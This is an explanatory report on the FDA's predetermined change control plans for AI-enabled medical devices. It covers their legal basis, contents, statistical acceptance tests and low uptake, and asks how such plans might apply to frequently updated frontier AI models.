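# FDA predetermined change control plans and the approval of frontier AI models that keep changing

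## Why are products that keep changing hard to approve?

Premarket authorization is a regulator's permission to sell a product, which the maker must get before the first sale. In the United States, new drugs and many medical devices need it, and a nuclear plant needs a comparable licence before it runs. The regulator studies evidence about the product as it exists at the time of review, including its design, materials and test results. That evidence supports the permission only to the extent that the version people use matches the version that was tested. A hip implant can match its tested version for years, but software can stop matching within weeks because the maker can send every user a new version overnight. Makers of software that learns from data also have a continuing reason to update it, since more data often makes it better.

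The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced this problem when makers began to build machine learning into devices. Its answer is the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which FDA authorizes together with the device. The plan states which changes the maker may later make without a new submission and how the maker must test them. FDA proposed the idea in an April 2019 discussion paper. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) described the development of AI devices as "an iterative process" and set out what such a plan should contain.

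The most capable general AI models also change often. Most are not medical devices, so FDA does not regulate them. But their changes pose the same difficulty, and FDA's rules are a good example of how a regulator deals with it.

### The three device routes and the default rule on changes

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely decides the route to market. Most devices that need FDA's permission take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker notifies FDA and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, and FDA clears it. FDA has used this process to classify devices that came onto the market on or after 28 May 1976, according to *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification Requirements; Class I Devices* (2001). De Novo classification is for a new kind of device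 that has low or moderate risk but no counterpart on the market; later devices can then claim equivalence to it. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk class, which includes pacemakers. For these devices, the maker can't rely on equivalence and must supply evidence, usually from clinical studies, that gives a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), the maker of a 510(k) device must file a new notification before selling it with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The regulation's examples are changes in design, material, chemical composition, energy source and manufacturing process. A major change in the intended use, the purpose for which FDA authorized the device, also requires a new notification. Devices authorized through the De Novo route generally follow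 the same rule.

The word "could" means that the maker cannot wait for proof of an effect, while "significantly" means that some changes are too small to bring to FDA. The maker first decides whether a change meets the test. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, summarized FDA's advice that the maker should start with a risk-based assessment and expect to need a new 510(k) if the change is meant to improve a clinical outcome significantly. This is a particular difficulty for AI because developers usually release a new version of a model because it performs better, and under this test a large enough improvement is itself grounds for going back to FDA.

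PMA devices face a broader test, which does not require the effect of a change to be significant. Under 21 CFR 814.39(a), the company must submit a supplement, an application to change an already approved product, before it makes "a change affecting the safety or effectiveness of the device". FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* lists changes to labeling, packaging, sterilization, circuits, performance specifications and the choice of factory among those that need a supplement if they affect safety or effectiveness. FDA also includes this duty in its *PMA Conditions of Approval*. But the company again judges first whether a change needs a supplement, because *PMA supplements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, places that burden "primarily on the PMA holder".

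### Four ways to treat a change

Regulators in different fields use different terms for product changes, but their options for handling them fall into four types. This grouping is meant to help comparison and is not an official classification.

- Prior approval: the company applies and waits for a decision before it makes the change.
- Notification: the company tells the regulator and may go ahead unless the regulator objects in time. In a weaker form, it reports the change afterwards.
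- Company judgment: the company decides, under a legal test, that the change needs no permission, and keeps a record of its reasons.
- A plan approved in advance: the regulator authorizes a description of the change, and the tests it must pass, before the change exists. The company then does the rest itself.

FDA's rules for PMA devices allow for all of them. Changes need prior approval by default, and larger changes need more review. A significant change to design or software requires a "180-day" supplement, which FDA reviews in depth. A new indication for use (such as a new condition or group of patients) requires a larger supplement with substantial clinical data and possibly review by an outside advisory panel. A redesign that amounts to a new generation of the device may need a new PMA.

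Notification covers changes to manufacturing methods. The maker sends a 30-day notice and may proceed 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA replies that the notice is inadequate. A maker can strengthen a warning on the label even sooner. FDA must first acknowledge that the change qualifies, but the maker doesn't have to wait for FDA to approve the new wording. Company judgment covers changes that do not affect safety or effectiveness, which the maker documents in its own files. FDA's examples include merging two standard operating procedures into one.

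FDA's rules for device changes include a minor provision, unrelated to AI, for approving a plan in advance. A maker that wants to extend a device's expiration date based on new stability tests must submit a supplement unless FDA has already approved the protocol for those tests. With an approved protocol, the maker runs the tests, extends the date and includes the change in its next periodic report. A PCCP applies the same logic to changes in how the software itself works, which is a much larger matter to settle in advance than a shelf life.

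Each option carries a different risk of error. Prior approval can stop a bad change before it reaches patients, but it also delays good changes, including repairs. Under notification, the regulator has to spot any problem within a fixed number of days. If the company judges the change itself, the regulator may not learn of a mistake until an inspection or an injury. When the regulator approves a plan in advance, it has to rely on the plan's tests because there is no finished change to examine. If those tests measure the wrong thing, a harmful change can pass them and be released with the regulator's authorization.

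### The layers of a frontier model

A foundation model is a general AI model that companies build other products on, and a frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Familiar examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Users of ChatGPT or Claude interact with a product made of several parts, with the model as the base, and the company can change each part separately.

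A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during its training. A company changes them when it trains a new model or trains an existing one further, which is called fine-tuning.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default on 22 January 2026 through a system prompt update, which requires no training.

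Scaffolding is the software around the model: tools, memory, and the loops that let it work through a long task as an agent. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four GPT-6-series models that the company offered in "healthcare" configurations on 24 November. Each configuration pairs an existing model with scaffolding for clinical questions and runs its web searches on a dedicated index of medical sources. In September, Google (2026) replaced the built-in tools of its Antigravity agent. The agent no longer needs shell commands to search files by name and content, and it edits a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file.

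A company can also change how much computing effort a model spends on each answer. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. In the same update it shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, and it corrected the error on 4 February. For 25 days, people who had chosen that setting got less thinking than before under the same label.

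Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as filters on inputs and outputs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Anything they flag goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, said it had set the filters cautiously, and promised to refine them after launch. It later loosened the biology filters to reduce false alarms, according to an announcement on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Google sells a "cyber permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon to approved users, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), and Google Cloud added a cyber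 permissive version of Gemini 4 Neon in November.

Besides these five layers, the software that feeds and runs the model can also change. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. When it made a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March, it told customers they did not need to do anything. Outsiders cannot always tell which layer has changed. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May, it said the responses would be easier to read and have fewer bullet points, but did not say what it had changed to produce those effects.

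### Fixed versions and moving names

To authorize a frontier model, a regulator would have to specify what it was authorizing. Developers who build on these models already face this question, because they must name a model when they reach it through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed and often dated version. OpenAI explains on its developer page *Chat Latest* that snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its behavior stays consistent. The name "chat-latest" instead refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI warns that it will regularly update the underlying snapshot.

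OpenAI logged a new snapshot behind the name "chat-latest" six times between 5 May and 24 November 2026. The meaning of the name also changed. In June it referred to the latest "Instant" model, and from August to the latest model available to certain paying subscribers.

A version number does not guarantee that a model will stay the same. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began automatically routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers have complained about models that change. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's chat model "whose behavior won't change out from under published results".

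Like a published result, a regulatory approval could apply to a single snapshot of a model or to the product name. If it applied to a snapshot, someone would have to deal with each new snapshot as a change. Approval of the product name would need rules about what the company may offer under that name. Approving only the snapshot would still leave the system prompt, scaffolding and safeguards free to change.

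### The pace of releases in 2026

The dates below come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Google. For OpenAI and Google, they are the dates of release to developers. The table leaves out voice, image and other specialist models, and several smaller models.

| Laboratory | Selected releases in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (24 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) |
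| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September), Haiku 5.5 (7 October) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (19 February), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August), 3.8 Flash (2 September), 4 Argon (13 October) |

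Anthropic's eleven launches averaged about one every three and a half weeks, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Not all of these models were at the frontier, since Haiku and Flash are small, cheap lines. But OpenAI's main releases alone (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2) came seven to eleven weeks apart.

If a regulator had begun a review of GPT-5.5 on 24 April and taken 180 days, as in FDA's 180-day supplement, it would have finished on 21 October. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Prior approval may still be possible, since companies choose this pace under competition and a government could decide that the benefits of review justify slower releases. But a regulator that insisted on approving every change first would have to work much faster than FDA's ordinary timetable or accept that it was setting the speed of the industry. The table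 lists only new models, and leaves out the changes to prompts, thinking time and filters made between releases.

A plan approved in advance might let routine changes go ahead without a separate review while the regulator keeps control over the rest. Whether it can depends on which changes to a frontier model could be authorized before they exist, who could authorize them, and on what evidence.

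## How does an FDA change control plan work?

FDA reviews a PCCP as part of the maker's submission for the device, so the maker has to describe each change and the tests for it before developing the change.

### From discussion paper to statute

FDA asked the public 18 questions in its 2019 discussion paper. It then let companies include plans in their submissions for some time before Congress explicitly authorized this, as Al-Faruque reported in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026). Congress did so on 29 December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

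FDA published draft guidance on change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found few differences between the two. The most noticeable was that FDA widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

On 18 August 2025, FDA reissued the guidance under the same title. FDA's *FY 2025 Real Time Report* classes the reissue as "Level 2" guidance, a category for existing practices and minor changes in policy. FDA still recommends the same three-part plan and accepts plans through the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes a decision flowchart and example scenarios in the reissued document, both of which were also in the 2024 version. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) identifies the August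 2025 version as FDA's current guidance and describes its recommendations as nonbinding.

### What the law requires and what FDA recommends

Section 515C (21 U.S.C. 360e-4) covers all devices, with or without AI. Its main effect is to let a manufacturer make changes that are "consistent with" a plan FDA has authorized without submitting a supplement for a PMA device or a new notification for a 510(k) device.

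Under the statute, FDA may authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes, so a maker cannot use a plan to promise later fixes for an inadequate device. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older device on which its clearance rests. The statute also allows FDA to require that a plan include labeling that users need as the device changes, notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes.

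Under another provision, a company that wants to claim equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version FDA authorized, before any changes under the plan. A version that FDA has never examined therefore cannot become the standard for the next device. If the original device's maker later obtains a new 510(k) clearance for the changed version, that version can also serve as a predicate.

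Section 515C does not mention the De Novo route. For De Novo devices, FDA relies on its separate power to classify new kinds of device. It expects to write "special controls", binding rules for one type of device, which may include requirements for a change control plan.

FDA guidance describes in more detail what a plan should contain. FDA uses "should" in the guidance to indicate a recommendation, and a maker may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations. A maker may also choose not to submit a plan. At a January 2025 webinar, transcribed in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), Jessica Paulsen of FDA called the PCCP "a fully optional mechanism".

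In practice the recommendations carry more weight than the word "should" suggests. A maker has to persuade FDA's reviewers, and if the maker cannot resolve the problems they find with its plan, FDA may authorize the device only after the maker withdraws the plan. Once FDA has authorized a plan, section 515C lifts the duty to file only for changes that are consistent with it, so a recommended test that the maker included in the plan becomes a condition for updating the device without filing again.

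FDA must also be able to trust the maker to carry out the plan. Every device maker must keep a quality system, a set of procedures and records for designing, producing and changing its devices. FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if it finds that the maker's production does not meet the quality rules. For a 510(k) device, it may withhold clearance of the plan if the maker's failure to meet them could present a serious risk to health.

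### The three parts of a plan

FDA explains its advice with hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care units that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor. The software sounds an alarm when its AI model detects patterns that occur as a patient's condition starts to become unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

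The plan's description of modifications lists each change and the reason for it. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. An entry that promised "improved performance" would be too vague. For the monitor, the maker would have to name the retraining, the expected fall in false alarms and the limit on any loss of sensitivity (the share of real events that the software detects). The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device.

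A PCCP's modification protocol specifies how the maker will develop, test and release each change. FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

Under data management, the maker explains how it will collect new data and keep them representative of the patients who will use the device. It also defines the reference standard, the best available way of establishing each patient's true condition. For the monitor, this could be the judgment of several clinicians who review each record. The maker must keep the final test data separate from the training data, and FDA recommends that the test data generally come from hospitals or clinics that did not supply training data.

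Test data is harder to keep separate from development over a series of updates than for a single product. Each time developers see how a model did on a test set, they learn something about that set, and later models may do well on it without being better for patients. FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

The retraining practices identify which parts of the software may change. A maker might adjust only some of a model's coefficients. If it also changes the model's architecture, FDA expects a reason for each alteration. The plan should name the event that triggers retraining, such as the arrival of a certain amount of new data, a fixed date, or drift (a gradual change in the data the device receives). The maker should also explain how it will limit overfitting, where a model learns accidental features of its training data that do not hold for new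 patients.

The performance evaluation part of the plan sets out the study design, performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The maker should test the whole device, since a change in software can affect the hardware it controls. It should also confirm that the device still meets the specifications the change was not meant to affect. FDA wants the changed device compared with both the original and the most recent version, which matters more as changes accumulate.

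If a change fails its criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the change. The maker may test again only if an analysis shows that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. Without this limit, a maker could repeat a test until an inadequate model passed by luck.

The update procedures describe how the maker will install a new version after a change passes, what it will tell users, and how it will watch for injuries and falling performance. For equipment with alarms, FDA asks how the maker will verify that the alarms still work after an update. It also asks whether there will be, "if applicable", criteria or a plan for rollback, which means returning devices to an earlier version. The rollback question is one of many suggestions in an appendix, and neither section 515C nor the guidance requires a rollback plan for authorization.

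The last part of the plan is the impact assessment, where the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol's tests control the risks. It should also cover how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making them all. Suppose the plan for the monitor allowed both retraining and a new brand of blood oxygen sensor. Each change might pass its tests alone, but the retrained model might do badly with the new sensor, so the maker should consider that combination in the impact assessment.

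FDA suggests a table that links each listed change to its methods in the protocol, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test. One stated goal of the protocol is for the maker to produce the same information it would otherwise have sent to FDA. The maker now keeps this evidence in its own records instead.

### Which changes fit

FDA wants a plan to contain only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

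FDA describes three types of change that may suit an AI device. A maker may improve a measured aspect of performance, such as sensitivity, by retraining on new data of the same kind. It may change the device's inputs, for example so that the device accepts images from another company's scanner. It may also adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients FDA has already authorized it for, once enough data on that subgroup are available.

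The table shows how FDA applies these ideas to five of its hypothetical devices.

| Device | Change that fits the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyzes images of skin lesions for primary care providers | Run on more phones and tablets with cameras that meet a minimum specification | Use images from a thermal camera, or offer the software directly to patients |
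| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retrain for patients with a particular condition, at the sites where this applies | Make the same change, but test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Ultrasound system that highlights possible abnormalities in the shoulder | Improve both sensitivity and specificity (the share of normal cases it correctly leaves unmarked) | Claim better performance in a particular group of children |
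| Software that flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Raise sensitivity and accept images from more X-ray machines | Also detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) |
| Imaging system for cancer, sold with an imaging drug | Find lesions faster without falling below set levels of sensitivity and specificity | Use data from a patient population outside the intended use, or change the dose of the drug |

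The maker of the X-ray software trained its pneumothorax function on the same images as its feeding-tube function, and the two were equally accurate. The pneumothorax function still needs a new submission, because FDA had never agreed to that purpose or to a way of testing it. The ultrasound example is stricter. FDA had already authorized the device for the children, and its performance for them had improved, but the change still needs a new submission because the maker had not listed it in the plan.

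Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use. FDA is slightly more flexible about the indications for use, which describe the condition a device addresses and the patients it is for. Most new indications do not belong in a plan because FDA would find it difficult to judge in advance whether the device would remain safe and effective. A maker may be able to include some narrow ones, such as use with an additional compatible device.

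Which changes a plan can include also depends on the device. FDA considers each device's risks and benefits, so it may accept a change for one and refuse it for another, and more thorough testing can support a wider set of changes. At the webinar, someone asked whether the maker of a device with conventional algorithms could use a plan to add AI. FDA's Nicholas Petrick replied that this would be "a little bit problematic", since the studies for the AI might differ greatly from those for the original software. Aneesh Deoras, also of FDA, thought that a change would probably be too significant for a plan if it needed an investigational device exemption, the permission FDA requires before a clinical study of a device that poses significant risk.

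The guidance covers generative AI, but FDA's Amir Khan said the guidance makes no specific recommendations for it. FDA addressed generative AI in an August 2026 discussion paper and, according to Covington (2026), suggested scaling change management to a device's risk.

### Automatic, manual, global and local updates

Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market when FDA finished its guidance were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time. The maker of a locked device can still replace the model, but the model does not change by itself while in use.

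FDA calls an update manual if a person has to act, review or decide at some stage before release. In an automatic update, also called continuous learning, software makes the change without that step. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set guardrails, or limits on how far the software may change the device, and urges them to discuss such plans with FDA before they apply. If the monitor's model retrained itself every night, for example, the protocol would have to catch a bad version without anyone looking at the results.

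The maker also chooses where a change applies. A global update gives every device the same new version, while a local update adapts the device to one hospital or even one patient. For local updates, the maker has to state which local conditions justify a change, and users at each site need labeling that describes their own version. The ventilator software in the table is updated locally, since the maker installs the retrained model only at the sites where it applies.

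Local updates are also harder to test. A global update produces one new version, but if a maker adapted the ventilator software separately for 50 hospitals, there could be 50 versions, each with fewer local patients to test it on.

### One change through FDA's decision flow

Suppose the maker of the ventilator software has retrained its model for patients with a particular disorder. FDA's flowchart takes it through these steps:

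1. The maker checks whether the description of modifications lists the change. It does, since FDA authorized the plan with this retraining in it.
2. The maker checks whether it followed the modification protocol. This covers both the methods and the required results, which here include patient outcomes and rates of adverse events.
3. If it did, the maker documents the change and its analysis in the quality system and releases the new version. FDA receives no new submission.
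4. If the plan does not list a change, the maker applies the ordinary rules for changes to devices. A minor change may still go ahead without a submission.
5. If the plan lists the change but the maker did not follow the protocol, the maker again turns to the ordinary rules. It will probably need a new submission, because a plan contains only changes that would normally require one.

In one version of FDA's example, the maker reaches the last step. It retrains and tests the model on new data, but has to use a different reference standard than the protocol specifies. FDA concludes that the maker needs a new submission. The new standard might be as good or better, but FDA had agreed to a particular test, and the maker did not perform it.

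FDA calls it a deviation when a maker does not or cannot follow its plan. It is not a deviation if the maker decides not to make a listed change or files an ordinary submission for one. FDA strongly encourages makers who think a deviation is insignificant to discuss it with the reviewers.

A deviation from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", in FDA's words. These legal terms can apply even to an uncontaminated device with an accurate label. Under the Act, a high-risk device is adulterated if it lacks the PMA approval it needs, and a device is misbranded if its maker has failed to file a required 510(k) notification. Section 515C excuses the maker from filing only while its changes are consistent with the plan. Once a change departs from the plan, the ordinary duty to file returns, and a maker that has released the change without meeting that duty is selling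 a device without the authorization it needs. The Act prohibits such sales, and FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

The guidance is therefore backed by legal consequences, even though it is nonbinding. But the flowchart has no step for FDA to check the maker's results before release, so a maker's mistake about whether it followed the protocol can go unnoticed. The same can happen when a company judges a change under the ordinary rules.

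### Changing the plan and informing users

A maker that wants to use a revised plan must submit it to FDA together with the device. This is because FDA regards the authorized plan as one of the device's technological characteristics and expects that a change to it will generally affect safety or effectiveness significantly. FDA asks for a summary of the differences and, where practicable, a copy with tracked changes.

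The review can be narrower than the first one. If the device itself has hardly changed, FDA intends to focus on the plan. It does not intend to reassess whether changes the maker has already made under the old plan were adequate, but it needs a summary of them to understand the current product. The maker of a 510(k) device may be able to use a "special 510(k)", a submission for changes that a company makes to its own device and can evaluate with well-established methods.

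Makers also have to return to FDA to add a plan to a device that is already on sale. If a maker significantly changes its device outside the plan, the old plan does not carry over automatically, because FDA authorized it for a particular version. To keep a plan, the maker has to include one in its new submission. Regulators elsewhere may be more flexible. Al-Faruque reported that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum said in an August 2026 document that some jurisdictions may allow minor changes to a plan without a new authorization.

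FDA recommends that makers state in the labeling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized PCCP, so that users know updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they use it. When the maker releases a change, it should update the labeling, for example through a version history, to describe the change, the device's current performance and the supporting data.

The labeling should not describe a planned change as though it had already happened. FDA considers such a description misleading, and it could make the device misbranded. FDA also asks makers to consider whether users might read the new labeling before they install an update, and whether they might refuse the update.

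Anyone can learn about the plan from the public summary of FDA's decision. FDA recommends that the summary include the planned changes, testing methods and performance requirements, but the maker may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. An outside researcher may therefore know that a maker can retrain its model without knowing every detail of how the maker will test the retrained model.

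### The patient monitor in numbers

The plan for the intensive care monitor has two acceptance criteria. The retrained model must produce significantly fewer false alarms than before, and its sensitivity must not fall below the original device's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

The maker needs both criteria because one is easy to meet at the expense of the other. If the software sounds an alarm only when the signs are very strong, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more patients who are in danger.

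FDA's example uses letters in place of numbers, but FDA wants a real plan to give specific values whenever possible. Suppose the original device has a sensitivity of 92% and the margin is 3 percentage points. The retrained model must have a sensitivity above 89%.

The maker cannot simply compare the test result with 89%, since any test uses a limited sample and the result depends partly on chance. It calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of values for the true sensitivity that are reasonably compatible with the result. The model passes only if the lower end of this range is above 89%. A common approximation for the lower end is

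p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of events that the model detected and n is the number of events in the test. Two tests with almost the same sensitivity can then lead to different decisions:

| Events in the test | Events detected | Measured sensitivity | Lower 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 921 | 92.1% | 90.4% | Pass |
| 200 | 184 | 92.0% | 88.2% | Fail |

The model in the smaller test detected the same share of events as the original device, but it fails because 200 events are too few to rule out a true sensitivity below 89%. With a measured sensitivity of 92%, the maker would need at least 315 events to pass. Planning on 315 would still be risky, because a model whose true sensitivity is 92% will score below 92% in about half of all tests. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing, the maker would need about 640 events.

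For simplicity, this calculation uses the normal approximation and treats the original sensitivity of 92% as exactly known, although the maker would have estimated it from a sample too. It also assumes that the events are independent, which would not be quite true if several came from the same patient. The Wilson method, a more accurate way to calculate the interval, gives lower bounds of 90.3% and 87.4%, so the decisions stay the same.

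The margin also allows a real decline in detection. In a test with 1,000 events, a model that detected only 908 would pass, with a lower bound just above 89%. The maker and FDA would have agreed in advance that fewer false alarms were worth this small decline. That is a clinical judgment, and the statistics can only show whether a model stays within the agreed limit.

If the model also meets the criterion for false alarms, the maker updates the labeling, informs users, records the change and releases it.

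### An ability that the plan did not foresee

In another FDA scenario for the same monitor, the maker retrains the model under the protocol, this time to improve its sensitivity. In tests, the new model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate as the previous version, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add this ability to the device's indications for use, and FDA concludes that the maker must file a new submission to do so.

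FDA's reasoning depends on the maker's wish to claim the newly discovered ability, which would change what clinicians use the device for. The plan also had no methods for testing predictions about a patient's future condition, because all of its criteria concerned detecting instability at its onset. A test of prediction would have to measure other things, such as how early the warnings come and how often the predicted event doesn't happen. Since the plan did not include this change, and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the ordinary rule for 510(k) devices applies.

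FDA does not treat discovering the ability as enough to require a submission. It also does not address whether the maker could release the retrained model and leave the ability out of the labeling. This model might not qualify for release under the plan anyway, because the plan requires a significant fall in false alarms and the rate had not changed from the previous version.

A harder case would be a model that reduced false alarms and passed every test in the protocol, but also gained the ability to predict. If the maker made no claim about prediction, the plan would appear to allow the release. The new ability could still affect patients, for example if the software began to sound alarms earlier than clinicians expected. The protocol's tests might not reveal this, because they cover only the specifications the maker wrote in advance.

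## How have the plans worked so far, and do they fit generative AI?

Few AI devices have a change control plan. For *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues searched FDA's databases for AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. They found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). FDA authorized the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023. A few plans are older, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates the earliest to 2020, before Congress had given them a legal basis.

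It is unclear why most device makers don't have a plan. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different levels of experience could generally get one authorized. They called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices and suspected that makers face barriers nobody has identified.

FDA's rules suggest some reasons a maker might not include a plan. A maker has to specify its planned changes and how it will test them when it applies, and a new product hasn't seen much use in hospitals by then. It gains nothing from a plan for minor changes, which need no submission anyway. Almost two of the three years in the study came before FDA finished its guidance in December 2024, so some makers may have been waiting for it.

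### What the counts cover

Radiology accounts for most AI devices. A 2026 preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers that specialty through April 2026. Its figures differ greatly from the 5.4% above, mainly because the percentages have different denominators.

| Figure | Devices counted | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 43 of 794 | AI devices in all specialties, authorized from 2023 to 2025 | 5.4% had a plan |
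| 34 of 870 | Radiology AI devices on FDA's list through April 2026, whatever their age | 3.9% had a plan |
| 34 of 37 | Radiology devices with a plan | 92% used AI |
| 170 | Devices with a plan in all specialties, with or without AI | A total, not a share |

AI devices account for 92% of radiology plans, but by the preprint's counts, only 3.9% of radiology AI devices have plans. The 3.9% probably understates current practice, since FDA's list goes back to 1995 and includes hundreds of devices that reached the market before plans were a realistic option. FDA cleared 22 of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans in 2025 alone, so use is growing, though from a very low level.

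### What outsiders can see

Dabek and colleagues also checked which parts of each plan were publicly described. They found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. They found all four for 72% of the plans. FDA treats notification as part of the protocol, but the study counted it separately.

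Among the plans that described notification, 70% relied on changes to the labeling or instructions, which a clinician who has used a device for a year may not reread. A third would show a message in the software, 30% would contact users directly and 18% would publish release notes. Just over half combined two or more methods, and the rest relied on one.

The radiology preprint scored public documents on an eight-point scale drawn from FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. For 9 of the 34 devices, FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve the difference by hand. No summary described continuous monitoring of the device's performance or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining.

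A public summary may lack detail even when the plan behind it is thorough, because the maker may leave out confidential information. For the devices that scored 0, FDA would hardly have authorized a plan with no description of the changes, so the description is presumably in documents that the public cannot see. The missing triggers may be there too, but an outsider cannot distinguish a maker that keeps strict triggers private from one that has none. The preprint recommends that FDA require standard public reporting of these controls as a condition of authorizing a plan.

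Both studies were based on documents, and neither followed a device through an update. Their figures therefore cannot show whether retrained devices found more disease, how often new versions failed their tests, or whether any version that passed later harmed patients. This evidence is harder to collect for changes made under a plan than for changes FDA reviews, because the maker keeps the test results in its own records. A researcher would need access to those records or would have to compare successive versions on the same patients.

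### The Harrison.ai petition

Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical images, wanted a larger change in the rules. It petitioned FDA to let a maker that already had one clearance market further radiology AI devices without a new 510(k) for each. The petition concerned computer-aided detection software, which marks possible abnormalities on a scan. Controls after sale would have replaced FDA's review before sale.

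The law allows FDA to exempt a type of moderate-risk device from the 510(k) requirement if it decides that the notification is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. The argument for an exemption here is that a company with a clearance has already shown FDA how it collects data, trains a model and tests it. If the company uses the same methods to detect another finding on the same kind of scan, a second review may cause delay and give FDA little new information. Monitoring also covers far more patients than a premarket study does.

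However, a company that is good at developing these devices can still produce a bad one. The accuracy of its fracture software is not evidence that its lung nodule software works, because the nodule software may have scarcer training data and a less certain reference standard. Missed findings are also hard to notice in use. A radiologist can see when the software has marked healthy tissue, but if both miss a nodule, nobody may know until the patient returns with symptoms. Controls applied after sale work poorly for errors that take months or years to discover.

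FDA refused the petition in April 2026, keeping the notifications and pointing to PCCPs instead. The radiology preprint says the refusal reaffirmed PCCPs as FDA's preferred framework for changes after sale.

A PCCP gives a company much less than Harrison.ai asked for. It covers changes to one device within its intended use, whereas the petition was about new devices. Adding a new finding, as in FDA's chest X-ray example, still requires a new submission. Harrison.ai's proposal would have relied on a company's record with an earlier product, while under a PCCP, FDA relies on a test it has read and agreed to, for a change it knows about.

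### A discussion paper on generative AI

Most plans that FDA has authorized are for devices with a narrow output, such as a mark on an image or an alarm. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, and a single device may answer an almost unlimited range of questions. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices with 26 questions for the public.

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. FDA says on its web page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers for the approaches the paper discusses. Covington warned that formal policy could be months or years away. FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to final guidance on PCCPs more than five years later.

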